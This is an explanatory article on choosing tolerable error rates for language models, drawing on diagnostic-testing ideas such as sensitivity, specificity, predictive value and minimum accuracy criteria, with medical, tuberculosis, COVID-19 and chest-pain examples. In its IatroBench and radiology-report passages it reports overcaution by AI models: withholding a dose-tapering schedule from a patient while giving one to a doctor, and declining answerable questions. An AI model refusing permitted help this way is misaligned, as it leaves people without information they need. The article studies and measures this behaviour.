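# Setting acceptable error rates for language models by use

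## Residual errors and the vocabulary of diagnostic testing

A large language model is a program that replies to questions and instructions using patterns from a very large body of text. People use these models to look up facts, summarise documents, draft contracts and ask about their health. The replies are often useful, but some are wrong. Better training, search tools and human review reduce the number of mistakes but don't eliminate them. The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong after all the safeguards.

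How much a given error rate matters depends on what people do with the answers. A clerk who saves hours of reading may accept an error in one summary out of fifty, especially if a colleague checks the important ones. The same rate in a tool that tells patients how many tablets to take could put people in hospital. The developer, a hospital or a regulator therefore has to choose a tolerable error rate (hereafter "the limit"), which is the highest residual error rate at which people may use a system for a stated purpose. The choice depends on the use context: the task, the users, the decisions that follow from an answer, the checks in place and the alternatives available.

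Medicine has long had to decide how much error to accept in diagnostic tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises tests knowing that each will give some wrong results; its *A Closer Look at Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Diagnostic Testing* (2020) states that "No test is 100% accurate". Specialists in diagnostic testing urge researchers to set minimum acceptable criteria, the lowest accuracy that would justify a test's intended use, before a study begins. They also have a settled vocabulary for the ways a result can be wrong, and much of it applies to language models.

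### The two-by-two table

A study of a test's accuracy gives each person two verdicts. One comes from the test. The other comes from the reference standard, which Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, describe as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. If both verdicts are a plain yes or no, every person falls into one of four cells. Suppose that 10,000 people take a test for an infection, that 1,000 of them have it, and that the test finds 80% of the infected and clears 98% of the rest:

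| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 800 | 180 | 980 |
| Test negative | 200 | 8,820 | 9,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the test flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the test clears, here 8,820 of 9,000, or 98%. Prevalence is the share of all tested cases that have the condition, here 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%.

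Korevaar and colleagues prefer to summarise the table with two figures, sensitivity and specificity, rather than one accuracy figure, partly because a missed infection and a false alarm usually have different consequences. A manufacturer can also reach almost any sensitivity by moving the cut-off for a positive result, and reporting specificity reveals the resulting increase in false alarms. A test that flagged everybody would miss no infections but would be worthless, because its specificity would be zero.

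Neither figure answers the question of a patient who has just had a positive result, which is how likely the result is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. In the table it is 800 out of 980, or about 82%. (The negative predictive value is the matching figure for negative results, here about 98%.) As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

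Prevalence appears in both the numerator and the denominator of positive predictive value, and has a large effect on it. On 3 November 2020, FDA wrote to laboratories and health care providers after reports of false positives from rapid COVID-19 tests in nursing homes. CLP Magazine's *FDA Warns of False Positives for COVID-19 Antigen Tests* reproduces the letter. In the letter's example, a test with 98% specificity has a positive predictive value of just over 80% when 10% of people are infected. The same test's value falls to about 30% at 1% prevalence and to 4% at 0.1%, where 96 of every 100 positive results are false. FDA did not state a sensitivity, but the 80% in the table above gives values very close to all three. At 0.1% prevalence, 10 people in 10,000 are infected and the test finds 8 of them, but it also gives false positives for 2% of the other 9,990, or about 200 people.

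Korevaar and colleagues write that a test's accuracy "is not a fixed property" and typically varies with the setting and the way people use the test. Textbooks usually simplify this by treating sensitivity and specificity as stable, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as "generally considered stable for a given test", in contrast to predictive values. As an example of the variation, University of Arizona results that MedTech Dive summarised in 2020 showed that a rapid test made by Quidel found 80% of infections in people with symptoms and 32% in people without them. The study was unpublished at the time and Quidel disputed what it meant, but FDA's guide gave a similar warning about people without symptoms. A change of users can therefore alter the error rate through both prevalence and the test's own performance.

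### From tests to models

A model that is allowed to abstain can decline a question or reply that it does not know. Questions then differ in whether the model's answer would be right and whether the model gives one. In the terms of diagnostic testing, the decision to answer corresponds to a positive test result, and a question the model would get right corresponds to a patient who has the condition.

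Sensitivity here is how often the model answers when it would be right, and specificity is how often it declines when it would be wrong. Prevalence corresponds to the share of all questions the model would get right if it answered every one. Positive predictive value is the share of given answers that are correct, so the error rate among given answers is one minus that value.

A hypothetical model with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity receives 10,000 questions from each of two groups of users. It would get 90% of the first group's mostly routine questions right, but only half of the second group's harder questions.

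| | 90% would be right | 50% would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 8,550 | 4,750 |
| Answered, wrong | 200 | 1,000 |
| Declined, would have been right | 450 | 250 |
| Declined, would have been wrong | 800 | 4,000 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of given answers | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 2.0% | 10.0% |

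The second group gets wrong answers more than seven times as often, from the same system with the same settings. A single advertised error rate is an average over some mixture of questions, so it is a poor guide for a user whose questions don't resemble that mixture. A medicines-information assistant that answers 10,000 patient questions a day about doses, side effects and interactions would give about 230 wrong answers a day at the lower error rate in the table and about 1,740 at the higher one.

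The last two rows of the table differ only in their denominators, and published figures do not always make clear which rate they report. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) presents both wrong answers divided by answers given and wrong answers divided by all questions. The second rate equals the first multiplied by coverage. A patient reading an answer needs the first rate. The second can be low merely because a system declines most questions, and it is zero if the system declines all of them.

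Model developers and testers often publish another figure, the "hallucination rate", where a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement in a model's output. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including declined questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the complement, a "non-hallucination rate", which is close to specificity except that its denominator also includes declined questions that the model would have got right. In the worked example, the model answers 20% of the questions it would get wrong, instead of declining them, in both groups. The published formula for the hallucination rate gives 13.8% for the first group and 19.0% for the second, so needless caution makes a model look better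 at recognising its own errors than it is.

The name "hallucination rate" is also easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, but only roughly one in four of the answers it gave was wrong. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% of all the questions correctly.

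Even the one-in-four figure applies only to that set of questions. Jackson and colleagues chose questions hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, and they gave the models no search tools. In medicine, *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that researchers set the prevalence in an accuracy study when they recruit people with and without the disease, so it need not match the prevalence among real patients. Benchmark scores likewise depend on which questions are chosen. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, most models' net scores fell, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the drop to the new question set, not to any decline in the models.

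It is worth measuring a model's readiness to answer separately from its ability to answer correctly, since two models can match on one and differ widely on the other. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small and fairly old models, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama described 30.0% of them wrongly and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Most benchmarks give credit for lucky guesses but none for declining, so a table showing only accuracy would have ranked the two models equally.

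Sensitivity and specificity are harder to measure for a language model than for a diagnostic test. A laboratory can apply the reference standard to everyone, including people who tested negative, but when a model declines a question, there is no answer to grade. Researchers have to find out what the model would have answered, usually by asking it the same question under other conditions. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) compares a model's responses before and after training that encourages it to admit ignorance. The paper's "prudence score" corresponds roughly to specificity and its "over-conservativeness score" to one minus sensitivity. Its overall honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

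A second comparison of this kind shows why needless declines matter. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models on questions about radiology reports, with and without a worked example of an unanswerable question in the prompt. With the example, the models declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered without it. Their earlier answers to those questions had averaged 0.701 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.745 for the questions they continued to answer, a difference that chance could explain. The example made the models more cautious but not detectably better at identifying their own bad answers.

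### Where the comparison fails

A language model returns prose rather than one of two results, as a swab test does. Jackson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only for short, exact answers such as a date, a name or a number, but they still needed a category for partly correct answers. For the heating value of one kind of coke, for example, they counted 24.8 as right, 25 as partly right and 28.0 as wrong. For longer work, which needs other methods, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of legal work in which a panel of three language models grades each document against a list of criteria. A single material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero. This rule reduces a long document to pass or fail, but it treats a document with one invented citation the same as a document with twenty.

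It can also be unclear whether a model has answered or declined. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses an automated grader to decide whether a model has abstained. The grader's instructions count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, but not a direct answer that lacks sufficient caveats. The grader must judge how many caveats are sufficient. A reply that names a dose and then advises the patient to check with a pharmacist could be graded either way, and reclassifying such replies changes both the coverage and the error rate.

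The error rate of an answer also depends on how many claims it contains. If an answer about a medicine makes ten factual claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of such answers will contain at least one error. An error limit therefore needs to specify whether it applies to each claim or to the whole answer.

The four cells also give every error in a cell the same weight. This is tolerable for a COVID-19 test, since most people with a false positive face similar consequences, perhaps a few days of isolation and a second test. The consequences of wrong answers from a medicines assistant vary much more. An answer that misstates the year a drug came to market counts the same as one that multiplies a child's dose by ten.

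Reference standards are imperfect in medicine too. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* recounts how doubts about "gold standards" led researchers to prefer the more modest term "reference standard". In the Quidel dispute, the company's spokesperson argued that the laboratory method used for comparison can pick up harmless fragments of virus weeks after an infection. But a test for one disease at least has one agreed comparison. If a patient asks a model whether a drug is safe to take while breastfeeding, the package leaflet, a national formulary and an experienced pharmacist may each give a different answer. Whoever grades the model has to pick one, and the measured error rate will depend partly on that choice.

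Models also change much faster than diagnostic tests do, and not always for the better. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by 4 points. When Anthropic moved from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. A hospital that had measured its error rate with the older version of either model would have had to measure it again with the new one.

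## How minimum accuracy is set for a diagnostic test

A trial of a new drug starts from a claim that its results could refute, usually that patients do better with the drug than without it. Most studies of diagnostic tests do not. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published accuracy studies, of which only 12% reported a statistical test of a relevant hypothesis and no more than 11% justified their sample size. Researchers who never state how accurate a test must be can present almost any result as favorable.

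Showing that a test beats guessing doesn't help much, because researchers normally know that before an accuracy study begins. A single minimum for all tests, such as 50% for both sensitivity and specificity, doesn't help much either, because it can reject a useful test. Korevaar and colleagues describe a test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity that could be valuable as a first check, since it would miss one in a thousand people with the disease and spare 30% of those without it further testing. The minimum therefore has to depend on how the test will be used, and their method derives it in steps.

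### From the clinical pathway to two percentages

The researchers first describe the existing clinical pathway: the target condition, the patients, the setting, and the other tests used. They then define the new test's role. A triage test comes before an existing test and determines who gets it, an add-on test comes after it, and a replacement test takes its place. A new test may also create a new pathway, as a first screening programme does.

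Next, the researchers estimate prevalence, because the balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on it. The estimate comes from a systematic review, a small pilot study or clinicians' opinions. They then trace what happens to patients after each kind of result, and ask how many missed cases and how many false alarms per 100 patients would be acceptable given the harm each does. They use the answers to set the minimum acceptable criteria.

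The worked example is a study of sore throats in children that co-author Jérémie Cohen led in 2015. About a third of these sore throats are caused by group A streptococcus, a bacterium treated with antibiotics, and the rest by viruses. Symptoms don't separate the two well. A rapid swab test misses about 14% of the bacterial infections, and a laboratory culture can take 48 hours. Cohen's team wanted to know whether a rule based on signs and symptoms could identify children at very low risk of bacterial infection, who would go home without antibiotics, and children at very high risk, who would get them at once. Only the children in between would need a swab. A missed infection can lead to a longer illness, spread to other people and complications such as rheumatic fever. A false alarm leads to unnecessary antibiotics, which can cause side effects, cost money and contribute to resistance.

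The team assumed that 35 of every 100 children had the bacterial infection. Experts had said that a strategy for sore throats should find at least 80–90% of infections. The team set the minimum at 85%, which meant giving antibiotics to about 30 of the 35. Doctors were prescribing antibiotics to at least 60 of every 100 children, and the team wanted to reduce this to 40. That left 10 courses for the 65 children without the infection, so the rule had to correctly identify the other 55 as uninfected. The minimum for uninfected children was therefore also 85% (55 out of 65).

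Both inputs to this calculation are judgements. Korevaar and colleagues also mention a survey in which 67 of 84 paediatricians would accept missing no more than 5% of streptococcal infections. At the 95% sensitivity this requires, the same cap of 40 courses would leave only about 7 for the uninfected children, and the minimum specificity would rise to about 90%. A rule that met the requirements of Cohen's team could fail both of these stricter ones.

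### How many patients the study needs

A study estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample, so a result slightly above the minimum could be due to chance. Korevaar and colleagues therefore require the whole confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) to lie above the minimum for both measures.

Cohen's team used existing data and made no sample-size calculation, so Korevaar and colleagues show how one might have gone. They suppose that a good rule really has 92% sensitivity, and they want a 90% chance that the study will show it to be above 85%. That takes 179 infected children. For specificity, with a supposed true value of 95%, 76 uninfected children are enough. Since only 35% of children with sore throats have the infection, the study must recruit 179 ÷ 0.35 = 511 children in all. (The paper misprints the division as a multiplication.)

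The required sample size depends heavily on the gap between the expected accuracy and the minimum. A rule with a true sensitivity of 88% would need about 1,120 infected children, or 3,200 children in all, to show that it exceeded 85%, according to the standard formula, which also reproduces the 179 and the 76. *Clinical Evaluation of a Tandem qPCR-CRISPR Assay for Multidrug-Resistant or Rifampicin-Resistant Tuberculosis* (2026) needed only 65 positive and 73 negative specimens because its gaps were wider, with minimums of 80% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity and expected values of 92% and 100%.

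None of the sore-throat rules passed. Five missed the minimum for sensitivity or specificity, and a sixth met both on its best estimates but had confidence intervals that extended below the minimums. Korevaar and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a failure, because the study may have been too small, the minimums too strict, or the test better suited to another role. A pass isn't conclusive either if many results are missing or the study's patients differ from those who will get the test.

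### Working back from the probability a doctor needs

Cohen's team started from a cap on antibiotic courses. *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2016) instead weighs the benefit of a correct positive result against the harm of a false one. *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research* (Kerr, 2021), written for a University of Washington course, explains the reasoning. People who have the condition and test positive make up prevalence × sensitivity of everyone tested, and each gets some benefit. People who test positive without having it make up (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity), and each suffers some harm. The test is worth using if the total benefit exceeds the total harm.

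Few people can say what the ratio of cost to benefit is. They find it easier to say how likely a disease must be before they would act on it. If R is the lowest probability that justifies acting, the ratio of cost to benefit is R ÷ (1 − R), and the condition becomes:

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) > [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × [R ÷ (1 − R)]

The left-hand side is the positive likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the test flags people with the condition divided by the rate at which it flags people without it.

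R can often come from existing practice. In one of Kerr's examples, researchers want a test to identify stage 1 colon cancer patients whose disease is likely to return within a year. The disease returns in 10% of stage 1 patients, and doctors don't normally offer them chemotherapy. Doctors do routinely offer it to stage 3 patients, whose risk without it is 30%, so 30% is evidently high enough to justify treatment. The minimum ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate is then (90/10) × (30/70), or about 3.9. A test with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of at least 79%.

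The same formula sets a much stricter requirement for ovarian cancer, which 25 in 100,000 women aged 50 to 64 develop in a year. If a positive result leads straight to surgery, and doctors will accept nine unnecessary operations for each cancer found, the ratio must exceed 444. A test that found 80% of cancers would then need 99.8% specificity. If women who test positive have an ultrasound scan first, and only those with a suspicious scan have surgery, the required ratio drops to 10.6 and the specificity to 92.5%. This assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent, which Kerr calls a big assumption.

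The formula also works for the hypothetical model in the previous section, which answered 95% of the questions it would get right and declined 80% of those it would get wrong. Suppose that 99% of the answers a medicines assistant gives must be right. For users with mostly routine questions, 90% of which the model would get right, the ratio must be at least 11, so the model must decline at least 91% of the questions it would get wrong. For users with harder questions, half of which it would get right, the ratio must be at least 99, so the model must decline 99% of the questions it would get wrong, and its actual rate of 80% is too low for either group.

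A minimum ratio alone isn't enough, because a test can reach it while missing nearly all cases. *Validation of epigenetic markers to identify colitis associated cancer* (2018) set a target that at least 20% of positive results be correct at a prevalence of 4%, which requires a ratio of 6. Of two statistical models set to roughly that ratio, one found 79.5% of cases with 86.9% specificity, and the other found 7.1% with 98.8% specificity. Korevaar and colleagues raise this weakness and suggest also limiting the number of people who must be tested to produce one positive result. Pepe and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes fairly uniform costs and benefits across patients, and add that a test that meets the target still needs studies of whether patients do better when doctors use it.

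### Opposite priorities for triage and confirmation

A negative result on a triage test usually ends the investigation, so no later test will catch a missed case. A positive result only sends the patient on to the next test, which can correct a false alarm. Triage tests therefore need high sensitivity but only modest specificity. Later in the pathway, a positive result may lead to surgery or drugs with serious side effects, with no further test to correct a false alarm. A confirmatory test therefore needs high specificity, and missing a few more cases is acceptable if doctors keep monitoring the patients it clears.

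*Setting clinical performance specifications to develop and evaluate biomarkers for clinical use* (2019) recommends different kinds of minimum for tests with different roles. For a triage test, developers should set an acceptable risk of false negatives as a safety threshold. For an add-on test meant to detect more disease, they should decide how many false positives they will accept for each true positive.

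Triage for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, already has a settled minimum accuracy. Korevaar and colleagues report that doctors now commonly require that no more than 3% of patients cleared without a scan have a clot within the next three months. This matches the rate after a normal pulmonary angiogram, an X-ray of the lung's arteries, so a new triage strategy has to be about as safe as that established test.

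The prevalence of a disease can call for a different balance of sensitivity and specificity than the test's role does. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* (2025) calculates that a test needs more sensitivity where the disease is common and more specificity where it is rare. *Assessment of the required performance* (Levecke, Coffeng and colleagues, 2021) found the same in programmes against intestinal worms, where specificity becomes more important than sensitivity as a programme nears elimination. A test that is adequate at the start of a programme can therefore become inadequate near its end. At 2% prevalence, for example, a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity gives 212 positive results per 1,000 people, and only 16 of those 212 people have worms.

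A medicines assistant that answers patients directly is like a confirmatory test, and its wrong answers are like false positives, because nobody checks an answer before the patient acts on it. If the assistant only drafted replies for a pharmacist to approve, a wrong draft would mostly waste the pharmacist's time, provided the pharmacist noticed the error.

### Tuberculosis: less accuracy for more access

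WHO's *Target product profile for tuberculosis diagnosis and detection of drug resistance* (2024) tells manufacturers what the World Health Organization (WHO) wants from new tests. Its minimum specificity is above 98% for every type of test, measured against a laboratory culture. Its minimum sensitivity varies with where health workers can use the test and what sample it needs, as Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues (2025), in *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings*, explain:

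| Where the test can run | Sputum sample | Other sample, such as urine or a swab |
|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory (low-complexity assay) | 90% | 80% |
| Clinic without a laboratory, with a portable instrument (near point of care) | 85% | 75% |
| Anywhere, with no instrument (point of care) | 80% | 65% |

The argument for the lower figures is that they would allow tests that reach more people. Only 47% of the people recorded as having tuberculosis in 2022 had taken one of the rapid tests that WHO recommends, and only about a third of testing sites offered them. Many children and people with HIV cannot cough up sputum. The number of cases a test finds depends on how many patients take it as well as on its sensitivity. Since 90 ÷ 65 is about 1.4, a test with 65% sensitivity finds as many cases as one with 90% sensitivity if it reaches about 1.4 times as many patients.

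Suppose that 10% of patients have tuberculosis. A test that detects 90% of cases finds 900 of the 1,000 cases among 10,000 patients. A more accessible test that detects 65% of cases, given to 13,850 patients, also finds 900, out of 1,385. The totals match because 385 of those 1,385 people never took the more accurate test. However, the more accessible test gives 485 sick people a false all-clear, instead of 100, and some of them may then stop looking for help. If it reached only 1.2 times as many people as the more accurate test, it would find 13% fewer cases.

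Wider access can make up for lower sensitivity but not for lower specificity, because testing more people also produces more false positives. At 10% prevalence, a test with 65% sensitivity and 98% specificity gives positive results that are correct about 78% of the time. At 90% specificity, only 42% would be correct. WHO wants health workers to start treatment on the day of the test, so most of the 58% with false positives could begin taking tuberculosis drugs they did not need.

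WHO's working group based the minimums on a model that used data from India, Kenya and South Africa to estimate the trade-off between accuracy and access. The group adjusted the model's results slightly after a survey of its members, a public consultation and a two-day meeting, aiming for figures that were ambitious but realistic. Kohli and colleagues call the criteria "indicative rather than absolute", and WHO can still recommend a test that falls short on some of them if it benefits patients enough. WHO (2025) published separate requirements for screening tests a year later.

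### COVID-19: making up a shortfall by repetition

FDA's *Template for Developers of Antigen Tests* (October 2021 version) recommends that rapid COVID-19 tests have a sensitivity of at least 80%. If a test falls short, its developer can propose repeated testing and show that the series as a whole reaches 80%. A test that finds 60% of infections each time would find 84% when taken twice, if its errors are independent.

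Errors on repeated tests are unlikely to be fully independent, since a person with too little virus in the nose for the first test may also have too little for the second. FDA therefore asks for clinical data on the whole series, not just a calculation. It also asks for instructions that state the interval between tests and a plan to make sure people repeat the test, such as selling it in packs of two or more. Repeating the test increases the chance of a false positive. If specificity is 98% and errors are independent, about 4% of uninfected people would get at least one false positive from two tests, compared with 2% from one.

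FDA asked for less proof than Korevaar and colleagues would. The template recommends at least 30 positive and 30 negative samples, and it applies the 80% minimum to the test's measured sensitivity, not to the lower end of the confidence interval. A test that finds 24 of 30 infections meets the recommendation, although its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%. The test would have to find 28 of the 30 to show with 95% confidence that its true sensitivity exceeds 80%. FDA wrote the template for emergency authorisations, when delaying a test also did harm.

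Other authorities chose different figures for COVID-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. *Meta-analysis of the clinical performance* (2021) found that by June 2020 the minimum sensitivities in Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom ranged from 85% to 98%, depending partly on the intended use. The minimum specificity was 98% in three of these countries and 98.5% in the fourth.

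### How many heart attacks a doctor may miss

Emergency doctors see many patients with chest pain, few of whom are having a heart attack. In *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005) argue that patients gain nothing from further testing if their risk of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a related emergency) is below 2.0%. They calculated this threshold with a formula that weighs the harm of false positives against the harm of untreated disease. About 25–30% of low-risk patients who go through the full set of tests get a false positive or unclear result. That usually means admission to hospital, and it can lead to an invasive examination of the heart's arteries that finds nothing wrong.

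Kline and colleagues then tested a computer program that estimates a patient's risk from earlier patients with the same characteristics. It estimated a risk below 2% for 1,670 of 7,059 patients. Within 30 days, 28 of the 1,670 (1.7%) turned out to have the syndrome, and three died. Those 28 were 4.7% of the 601 patients in the study who had the syndrome, so "the miss rate" is 1.7% or 4.7% depending on the denominator. Two of the authors worked part-time for the company that sells the program and had a commercial interest in a threshold that lets doctors send more patients home.

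In *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department*, Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2021) restate the 2% as an optimal miss rate, below which extra investigation may do more harm than good. This is slightly loose, because Kline's figure is a cut-off for individual patients, and a group of patients who all fall below 2% should average less than that. Stewart and colleagues also give the main objection, that clinicians may not be comfortable with such a rate.

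*The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (2018) reports that most emergency physicians consider a miss rate below 1% acceptable, and that Dutch general practitioners aim for 0.1–1.0%. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026) still uses 1% as its safety threshold. Two of the four risk scores in that study met it, with miss rates of 0.70% and 0.96%, while the other two had miss rates of 1.2% and 1.5%. Ordinary care may do worse. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* (2022) was planned on the expectation that 3% of the patients whom doctors in Asian hospitals treated as outpatients would have a major cardiac event within 30 days.

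Kline and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits drives much of the testing of low-risk patients. A doctor can be sued for a missed heart attack but rarely for an unnecessary scan, so the two errors have different consequences for the doctor than for the patient. But patients don't always want fewer false alarms. *Interpreting diagnostic accuracy studies for patient care* cites a breast screening survey in which 63% of women considered 500 or more false positives per life saved reasonable.

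How a survey question is framed may matter as much as who answers it. Asking only about missed heart attacks encourages an answer close to zero. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* (2021) describes a survey of about 300 general practitioners that covered both missed cases and unnecessary referrals. Most would accept missing 0.5–2.5% of cases, with at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each case of acute coronary syndrome. By Pepe's formula, accepting 50 unnecessary referrals per case means referring patients once their risk reaches 1 in 51, or just under 2%, which is almost exactly Kline's figure. A threshold of 1% would mean accepting 99 unnecessary referrals per case.

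## Describing the use and defining what counts as an error

Every minimum in the previous section depends on knowing who takes the test and what doctors do after each result. A language model needs the same kind of written description before anyone chooses a limit. This matters more than it does for a swab test, because patients can type any question into a model, including ones its developer never planned for.

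### Seven questions about the use

The table describes the medicines assistant and, for contrast, a version in which a pharmacist approves each answer.

| | Patients get the answer directly | A pharmacist approves each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | Patients and carers, most without medical training | The same people |
| What do they do with the answer? | Take, skip or change a dose, often within the hour | The same, once the pharmacist has replied |
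| What would they do without it? | Read the leaflet, ring a pharmacy, search the web or guess | Wait for a pharmacist to write a reply |
| Who checks it? | Nobody | A pharmacist, before the patient sees it |
| How many answers are there? | 10,000 a day | As many as the pharmacists can read |
| How soon does a mistake show? | Within hours after some overdoses, perhaps never if a drug just works less well | Often at once, to the pharmacist |
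| Can anyone undo it? | Often not, after the patient has taken the tablets | Yes, until the pharmacist sends the answer |

These entries constrain one another. If pharmacists spent a minute reading each draft, 10,000 drafts a day would take them 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. A service with three pharmacists must either give far fewer answers or send most of them unread, in which case the right-hand column no longer describes the service.

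A model's answer can depend on who asks. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave models matched clinical problems in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one problem, a patient who has taken alprazolam (Xanax) for three years has ten days' supply left and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's Claude Opus warned the patient of this and suggested ways to get a prescription, but withheld a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule in all five, with a warning that ten days was too short. The two versions also differed in wording and some clinical details. Gringras chose scenarios likely to provoke excessive caution, so such failures are probably less common in everyday use. Still, a developer who uses questions phrased by doctors to test an assistant meant for patients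 may miss them.

What users would do without the system matters because a wrong answer may replace something better or worse. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from doctors' real requests for specialist advice and included a "do nothing" option. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the individual AI systems. But inaction is easy to improve on. Many users of a medicines assistant would otherwise have rung a pharmacy, and the developer should record that as the alternative.

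The description also sets the task's scope. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats advice outside a feature's declared scope as a separate kind of failure, even if the advice is correct. If the medicines assistant correctly diagnoses a rash, the developer should count that as a breach of scope and keep it out of the error rate.

### Fabrications and omissions

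Fabrications are false or unsupported statements, which developers usually call hallucinations. Omissions are things the task required but the output left out. Graders can find fabrications by checking each statement, but to find omissions they need a list of what the answer should have contained. That list depends on the use. Zhou counts as an omission any missing critical fact that a competent expert would consider necessary for the intended task.

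Counting only fabrications would be easier, but in medicine it would miss most of the severe errors. In Wu and colleagues' study, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

It is less clear how to treat a refusal. Gringras scored harmful statements separately from harmful omissions, using two automated graders. One grader scored 551 replies as having a harmful omission, and the other scored 477 of those as harmless. Gringras attributes the disagreement to the second grader's scoring rules, which allow only a low harm score for a refusal that refers the patient to usable help. Two physicians who applied the same rules agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other. The problem was therefore how the rules defined harm, and a more capable grader would not have solved it.

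*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of both kinds of error. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote 450 clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each. Fifty doctors marked the notes on a platform called CREOLA. Two of them compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

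| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of these, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The headline percentages for omissions and fabrications have different denominators, which makes the two error rates look closer than they are. Per note, omissions were nine times as common as fabrications. Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely to harm patients. This is true when comparing one fabrication with one omission, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications.

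Of the 191 fabrications, 82 were invented information and 56 contradicted a relevant fact. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that the transcript did not support. The contradictions appeared mostly in the plan section of the note, where a colleague might act on them.

Changes to the instructions moved these numbers a great deal, as three of the experiments show:

| Instructions to the model (25 notes each) | Major fabrications | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
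|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with fuller rules on style | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The first prompt included a line saying that every decision was "life or death". The second replaced that line with practical rules, such as recording important negative findings and listing medicines in a fixed format. Major fabrications fell from four to one, but this could be chance, and several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which helped. Listing the facts first was meant to improve precision but reduced it. In a separate series, which produced notes in a fixed format for electronic records, successive changes reduced major omissions from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, while total fabrications fell only from 4 to 3.

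The 1.47% is therefore an average over set-ups that no clinic would use together. The "facts first" experiment produced 54 of the 191 fabrications. Without it, the rate would be about 1.1%, assuming its notes were of average length. In another of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes themselves and made slightly more fabrications than the model but fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts. They tested only one model, which is now old, so their method of counting is more useful today than their rates.

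### Similar averages, different errors

In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) had four models search 510 commercial contracts for 41 types of clause, such as a cap on liability. Experts had already marked which clauses each contract contained. Three runs per model produced 249,252 decisions. A model makes a false acceptance when it reports a clause the contract doesn't contain, and a false rejection when it misses one that is there. The false acceptance rate is one minus specificity, and the false rejection rate is one minus sensitivity. For the clauses that a model correctly found, an automated grader then compared the content with the experts' version.

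| Model | False acceptances | False rejections | Wrong content in clauses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 51.8% |
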